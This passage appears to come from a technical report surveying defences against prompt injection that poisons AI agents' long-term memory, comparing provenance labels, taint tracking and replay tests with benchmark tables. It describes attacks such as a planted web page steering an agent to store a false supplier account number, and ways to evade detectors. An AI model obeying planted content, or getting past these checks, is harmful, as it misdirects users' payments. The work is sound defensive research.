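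The choice of attack goals can change the result just as much. *The Devil is in the Context* classifies injections along nine dimensions, including whether the attack depends on a condition, arrives in several pieces or changes the agent's stored state. Nine benchmarks combined left 13% of the possible category pairs untested. For saved notes, the attack goals should include changing a value, omitting a warning and falsely claiming that another source agrees, as well as causing the extra tool calls that most benchmarks use.

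An evaluation should report what the investigators had to work with. A test that succeeds with the complete context, the original model and 50 reruns may fail on the partial record that a company normally keeps. The evaluation should therefore repeat the test with parts of the record missing and report the compute used each time.

The sample should be large enough to support the claimed miss rate. If a test missed none of 61 effective attacks, its true miss rate on similar attacks could still be nearly 5%. Supporting a claim that the rate is at most 1% would take about 300 attacks without a miss. Those attacks should be distinct, because 300 slight variations on one page would provide little more evidence than one page.

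## Testing notes written earlier, and labelling them by origin

Most of the tests described so far examine a tool call while everything that led to it is still in the agent's context. A stored note is harder to test, partly because it is free text. AttriGuard can often clear a bank transfer by finding the same recipient and amount in the second run, but two drafts of the Marlow Paper note will differ in wording even if the web page influenced neither. Fixing the model's settings doesn't remove this variation. He and colleagues set the temperature, which controls randomness, to 0 and fixed the random seeds, but some runs still differed. They attribute this mainly to providers sending requests to different model or server configurations.

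The note also paraphrases its sources, so an investigator can't always find them by searching for matching sentences. The sources may have changed too. If whoever wrote Marlow's page corrects the account number a week later, an investigator who opens the page will see nothing wrong.

The harm may also come several sessions later. In the payment session, the agent reads the note but not the page, so the investigator has to test separately whether the page influenced the note and whether the note influenced the payment. Memory systems that merge entries add more steps to test, because the agent may read a summary of several earlier notes.

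### What to log for a replay

To test the link from the page to the note, an investigator has to rebuild the context in which the agent wrote the note. The company therefore needs to record:

- the full context in its original order, including the operator's instructions, tool descriptions, user's request, tool results, recalled notes and the agent's own earlier messages
- the text of each page as the agent received it, since a web address only leads to the current version
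- the model version, the sampling settings and the date the agent was given
- the note as first saved, and every later edit or merge, with pointers to the entries that went into it
- who could have written each source, and anything the user confirmed
- for each later session, the memory search, the entries it returned and the actions that followed

*Clawed and Dangerous* (2026) proposes a smaller record for each memory entry. The record links the entry to the user's original intent, the planning step, the tool call that supplied the content and the permission under which the agent saved it. It also includes a signature, a label for the data's origin and an expiry date. These fields are enough to trace an entry to its source, but a replay also needs everything else the agent had read, because the page's effect may depend on it.

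The log has to be stored where the agent can't change it. *Flowsh* (2026) describes a command shell for agents that keeps origin labels on files between sessions and discards any label a command tries to write. Such protection seems rare. In a survey of agents' records, Wang and colleagues found few reports of logs that would reveal tampering.

In *Ask, Forget, Repair*, Motwani (2026) tested six current models, each working as a back-office assistant in simulated runs of 60 sessions. Some of the documents they read contained planted items, such as a false account number for a supplier. At the end of each run, the system withdrew every document that had carried one. Without source labels, between 67% and 93% of the planted items that a model had saved stayed in memory, because the system couldn't tell which notes came from those documents. With source labels, none remained. Motwani didn't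 measure how many legitimate memories the clean-up removed. The labels covered whole sessions, so a true fact noted in the same session as a planted one would also have been deleted.

### NeuroTaint: following a source across sessions

NeuroTaint is an after-the-fact test built for this problem. Cai, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Ghost in the Agent*, designed it to trace untrusted text to sensitive actions through copying, through influence on decisions and through memory. The system works like this:

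1. It builds a graph of the agent's tool calls and memory operations. When the agent saves something derived from an untrusted source, the system stores a label with it, and restores the label when a later session retrieves the entry.
2. When the agent takes a sensitive action, the system looks for copied content from each labelled source. It searches for a unique marker that it added to the source, then for overlapping text, then for similar meaning. It also compares the action with small pieces of the source, because one planted sentence in a long page barely affects the similarity of the whole.
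3. If it finds no copied content, it replaces the source with a neutral placeholder and asks a language model whether the agent would still have taken the action.

In the last step, a judge answers a counterfactual question, and the system doesn't rerun the agent to check the answer. It also tests one source at a time, so it can miss redundant causes.

Cai and colleagues tested NeuroTaint on TaintBench, their own set of 400 scenarios across 20 agent frameworks. Half of the scenarios contained a real influence. NeuroTaint found 93.5% of these, and 92.1% of its alarms were correct. The table shows its results for selected groups alongside those of FIDES, which treats a path from an untrusted source to a sensitive action as evidence of influence.

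| Scenario | Cases | Flagged by NeuroTaint | Flagged by FIDES |
|---|---|---|---|
| Influence across sessions or agents | 30 | 28 | 5 |
| Influence on a decision, with no copied content | 40 | 37 | 17 |
| Influence through repeated paraphrase | 42 | 35 | 31 |
| Influence from a source labelled trusted, or not labelled | 10 | 10 | 1 |
| No influence, source and action merely both present | 140 | 1 | 94 |
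| No influence, but source and action on the same topic | 14 | 14 | 9 |

The cross-session result is encouraging for notes. The comparison with FIDES is less informative because FIDES flagged nothing in four of the 20 frameworks, possibly due to a problem with the set-up. Those four account for 40 of its 92 misses.

NeuroTaint raised a false alarm in all 14 cases where the action resembled the source without coming from it. Leave-one-out makes the opposite error. If the supplier file and Marlow's page both list 4471, NeuroTaint would probably match the note to the page and report an influence without reaching the counterfactual question.

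The low rate of other false alarms may also be too optimistic. The researchers usually set the threshold for similar meaning at 0.60, but used a stricter 0.95 for what they call safe-control policies. If those policies applied to the harmless scenarios, a company that doesn't know which of its records are harmless would get more false alarms.

The evaluation included no adaptive attacks, so the published results don't show how often an attacker could succeed by wording a page so that its paraphrase falls below the similarity threshold, or by writing text aimed at the judge. *MemLineage* (2026) adds that NeuroTaint's labels have no cryptographic protection, so an attacker who can write to the memory store can relabel an entry.

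### Summaries that hide an untrusted source

A test that starts from the note's text may find no sign that the note came from outside. In *Memory Provenance Laundering in LLM Agents*, Xu, Xiao and colleagues (2026) studied how this sign can be lost when a model condenses a session into a short memory, which they call laundering. In one of their examples, a web page recommends a numbered workflow for future tasks. The model's summary presents the workflow as the user's own, and in a later session the agent treats it as the user's established habit.

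In tests where six small open models summarized cases based on AgentDojo, between 96% and 100% of the resulting memories presented outside content as the user's own history or as a confirmed procedure. A much smaller share of the attacks, between 5% and 49%, then succeeded. A test that measured only immediate harm would therefore have passed many memories that already no longer identified the source of their content.

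Their remedy, PPMF, keeps the source in a separate record that the summarising model can't edit. It follows this rule:

authority of a claim ≤ lowest authority among the sources that support it

Only a recorded confirmation by the user can raise a claim above this limit, and only for the same user, target, kind of action and scope. Before a tool call, ordinary code finds the memories that support the call's arguments and judges the call by the least trusted one. Reading needs hardly any authority, while sending, buying or changing a password needs the user's confirmation.

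The next table compares PPMF with simpler defences, with Qwen2.5-14B writing the memories. Each test set had 30 attacks and 12 harmless actions that the user had confirmed. The researchers wrote the second set, which they call adaptive, from templates that disguise the content, and did not refine it by testing it against a defence.

| Defence | Attack success, basic set | Harmless actions completed | Attack success, disguised set | Harmless actions completed |
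|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 93% | 100% | 93% | 100% |
| Filter for injection phrases | 93% | 100% | 93% | 100% |
| Filter for risky content | 20% | 50% | 93% | 100% |
| Check for words of confirmation | 40% | 0% | 3% | 100% |
| PPMF's rules without its source records | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| PPMF | 0% | 100% | 0% | 100% |

The filter for injection phrases had no effect because the summary no longer contained any. Asking a model to infer the source from the memory's text didn't work either. In a separate test on recorded AgentDojo runs, a strict version of this check blocked every harmless action, and a permissive one let through 98% of attacks.

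PPMF got perfect scores on a test that should be easy for a gate that checks for confirmations, because every harmless case came with a recorded confirmation and no attack did. The tests with damaged records are more useful. When 20% of the source records were missing, no attacks succeeded, but the share of harmless actions completed fell to 81%. When the researchers forged confirmations in 10% of cases, 9% of attacks got through. Xu and colleagues say that PPMF gives no guarantee if someone can corrupt these records.

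### Labelling every note by its origin

The simplest provenance rule labels a note as untrusted if the agent wrote it after reading untrusted text. *ClawMMU* (2026) traces the rule to Biba's "low-water-mark" policy of 1977, in which anything that reads untrusted data becomes untrusted. The software doesn't need to evaluate the text, only to track whether each passage came from the web or from the user.

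The label therefore doesn't depend on how strongly the page influenced the note. Copies of trusted text, conditional wording and text aimed at a scoring model can all keep an influence test from detecting anything, but the agent has still read the page. *Securing LLM-Agent Long-Term Memory Against Poisoning* (2026) likewise distinguishes signals that rewriting can alter, such as whether a memory looks malicious, from a recorded origin, which rewriting can't alter.

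Software can still lose labels or apply them wrongly. *MemLineage* points out that FIDES, introduced in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (2025), keeps labels only while the agent is running. They therefore don't protect a note in the next session. A subtler mistake is to label a recalled note by who wrote it. In *Origin Is All You Need*, Zhang, Huang and Gu (2026) propose a model design with separate labels for operator instructions, the assistant's earlier output, user input and external text. If software using such a scheme gave the Marlow note the assistant's label, the note would lose its connection to the web page. The label has to describe what the agent had read when it wrote the note.

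Labelling every note that untrusted content might have influenced also marks many harmless notes. Once an agent reads one web page, every later note in that session is labelled untrusted, as is anything another session derives from those notes. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) calls this label explosion. When everything is labelled untrusted, the label no longer helps separate harmful notes from harmless ones.

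Gregory, Domico and colleagues (2026), in *The Limits of Information-Flow Control Enforcement for Agentic Systems*, simulated how labels spread when several agents share a task. Direct links between agents reduced the spread, because information no longer passed through agents that didn't need it. Giving all the sensitive tools to a few agents also reduced it, but even the best arrangement couldn't stop it. This is partly because the simulation had no way to remove a label, but the result supports their conclusion that a working system needs a way to remove labels.

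### What strict separation costs

CaMeL treats text by its origin more strictly, planning the agent's work before the agent reads any untrusted content. He et al. compared it with AttriGuard on AgentDojo, using Gemini 2.5 Flash as the agent. The attack figures are averages over four static attacks, and the times come from one of those attacks.

| Defence | Attack success | Tasks completed without an attack | Tasks completed under attack | Time per task |
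|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 16.89% | 57.61% | 42.72% | 11 seconds |
| AttriGuard | 0% | 67.39% | 52.32% | 32 seconds |
| CaMeL | 0% | 38.04% | 42.52% | 165 seconds |

Out of 92 tasks, CaMeL completed 18 fewer than the undefended agent. AttriGuard's lead over the undefended agent is only nine tasks and may be due to chance. The comparison also covers only static attacks, and He and colleagues didn't include CaMeL in their adaptive test.

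Motwani directly measured the overhead of labelling stored notes, which can't be inferred from CaMeL's overhead because CaMeL also restricts how the agent plans. Each of the six models handled the same requests with no defence, with labels that the model could see, and with labels that the software enforced. An enforced label stopped an untrusted memory from triggering a payment or sending data until the user confirmed the action.

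Without a defence, between 2% and 93% of the planted items later caused a wrong action, depending on the model. Showing the labels cut this to 0–1% for four models but left it at 15% for GPT-6.1 Terra and 67% for Llama 4 Maverick. With enforcement, attacks succeeded only on Llama (4.7%), in every case because the simulated user approved a bad request. The attacks were fixed templates, so an attacker who adapted to the system would probably succeed more often.

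The wording of a planted document greatly affected what the models saved. The five models other than Llama saved something from 12% of the bluntly worded documents, but from 53% of those that stated the false value plainly. Marlow's page states the false account number plainly.

With no attacker present, enforcement reduced the share of requests that the agents completed correctly without involving the user from between 89% and 100% to 86% for every model. Each legitimate fact from outside required one exchange with the user, after which the system stored it as the user's own statement. The number of exchanges therefore grew with the number of outside facts, not with the number of payments that relied on them. Enforcement was much less burdensome than CaMeL's result might suggest, although the simulated user always knew the right answer and gave it at once.

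Labels without enforcement hindered the most cautious models more than others. Claude Sonnet 5.5, Gemini 3.8 Flash and Claude Haiku 5.5 completed only 70% to 75% of requests without involving the user. When the memory system merged the user's answer with an untrusted entry on the same topic, it marked the whole entry as untrusted, so the agent asked the user again. A company that uses labels should therefore keep trusted and untrusted entries separate when it merges notes.

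### Using a test and a label together

A company could use influence tests to remove labels from harmless notes. It is safer to let a positive test lower trust in a note without letting a negative test alone raise it.

An attacker wants a negative result and can work to get one. Suppose 2% of the labelled notes carry an attacker's influence, and the test flags 5% of the harmless ones. If the test misses 10% of attacks, a negative result lowers the chance that a note carries an attacker's influence from 2% to about 0.2%. If the attacker has adapted and the test misses 80%, the chance falls only to 1.7%. A company using the test sees the same negative result in both cases and usually can't tell which miss rate applies.

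If a note is already labelled "untrusted", a positive result adds something only if there is a lower level of trust. For example, an untrusted note might be available to the agent but unable to trigger a payment until someone confirms it, while a quarantined note would be unavailable until someone had investigated it. A positive result can also correct a wrong label. In TaintBench, NeuroTaint flagged all ten cases in which the influence came from a source that the system had labelled as trusted or hadn't labelled.

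One reasonable objection to this rule is that if negative tests never remove a label, harmless notes stay untrusted, and users may start approving requests without reading them. When Motwani's simulated user approved half of the bad requests instead of a tenth, attack success on Llama rose from 4.7% to 15.3%. A cautious rule that tires users out could therefore be less safe than a looser one. *GIF* (2026) proposes measuring how much each part of the input affects an output, so that a system can mark only the influential parts rather than the whole prompt. That may well be the better choice for low-stakes notes.

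An attacker who can't change an account number might still abuse the rule by publishing text that makes correct notes look influenced, so that the company quarantines them. A positive test therefore *may* lower trust, but doesn't do so automatically.

Some ways of raising a note's trust are safer than relying on a negative test. In *PerMIT* (2026), the system shows the user the exact stored text and, if the user accepts it, saves a trusted copy and leaves the untrusted original unchanged. The company can also have the agent write the note again without seeing the untrusted text. *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* describes a similar method, which identifies the messages that influenced a response and generates a new response from those messages alone. The new response can carry a less restrictive label because the model didn't see the other messages when generating it.

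A test that removes a text and reruns the agent produces a second note, written without that text. The company can save this note instead of comparing it with the original to decide whether the original is safe. This works only if every remaining text is trusted, including the agent's own messages, since anything the agent wrote after reading the removed text may repeat its claims.

For the supplier note, the rule gives these results:

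| Situation | Label | Test that removes the page | What the company does |
|---|---|---|---|
| The file lists 2093, and the page steered the agent to 4471 | Untrusted | The number changes | Quarantines the note and looks for others written after reading the page |
| The file and the page both list 4471 | Untrusted | No change | Keeps the label, and saves a new note written from the file alone |
| The file lists no number, and the user sent the agent to Marlow's website | Untrusted | The number disappears | Keeps the note as untrusted, and confirms the number before the first payment |
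| The page acts only under a condition that the replay didn't reproduce | Untrusted | No change | Keeps the label, and confirms the number before the first payment |

A rule that quarantined every positive result would discard a note the user had asked for in the honest lookup. A rule that trusted every negative result would let the agent pay the attacker in the conditional case. The asymmetric rule holds any payment based on an untrusted note until someone has confirmed the account.

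The confirmation is then the weak point. Motwani warns that a real user might answer the agent's question by reading the planted value back from the same email. The accounts staff could make the same mistake with Marlow's page, and the company would store 4471 as a trusted number.
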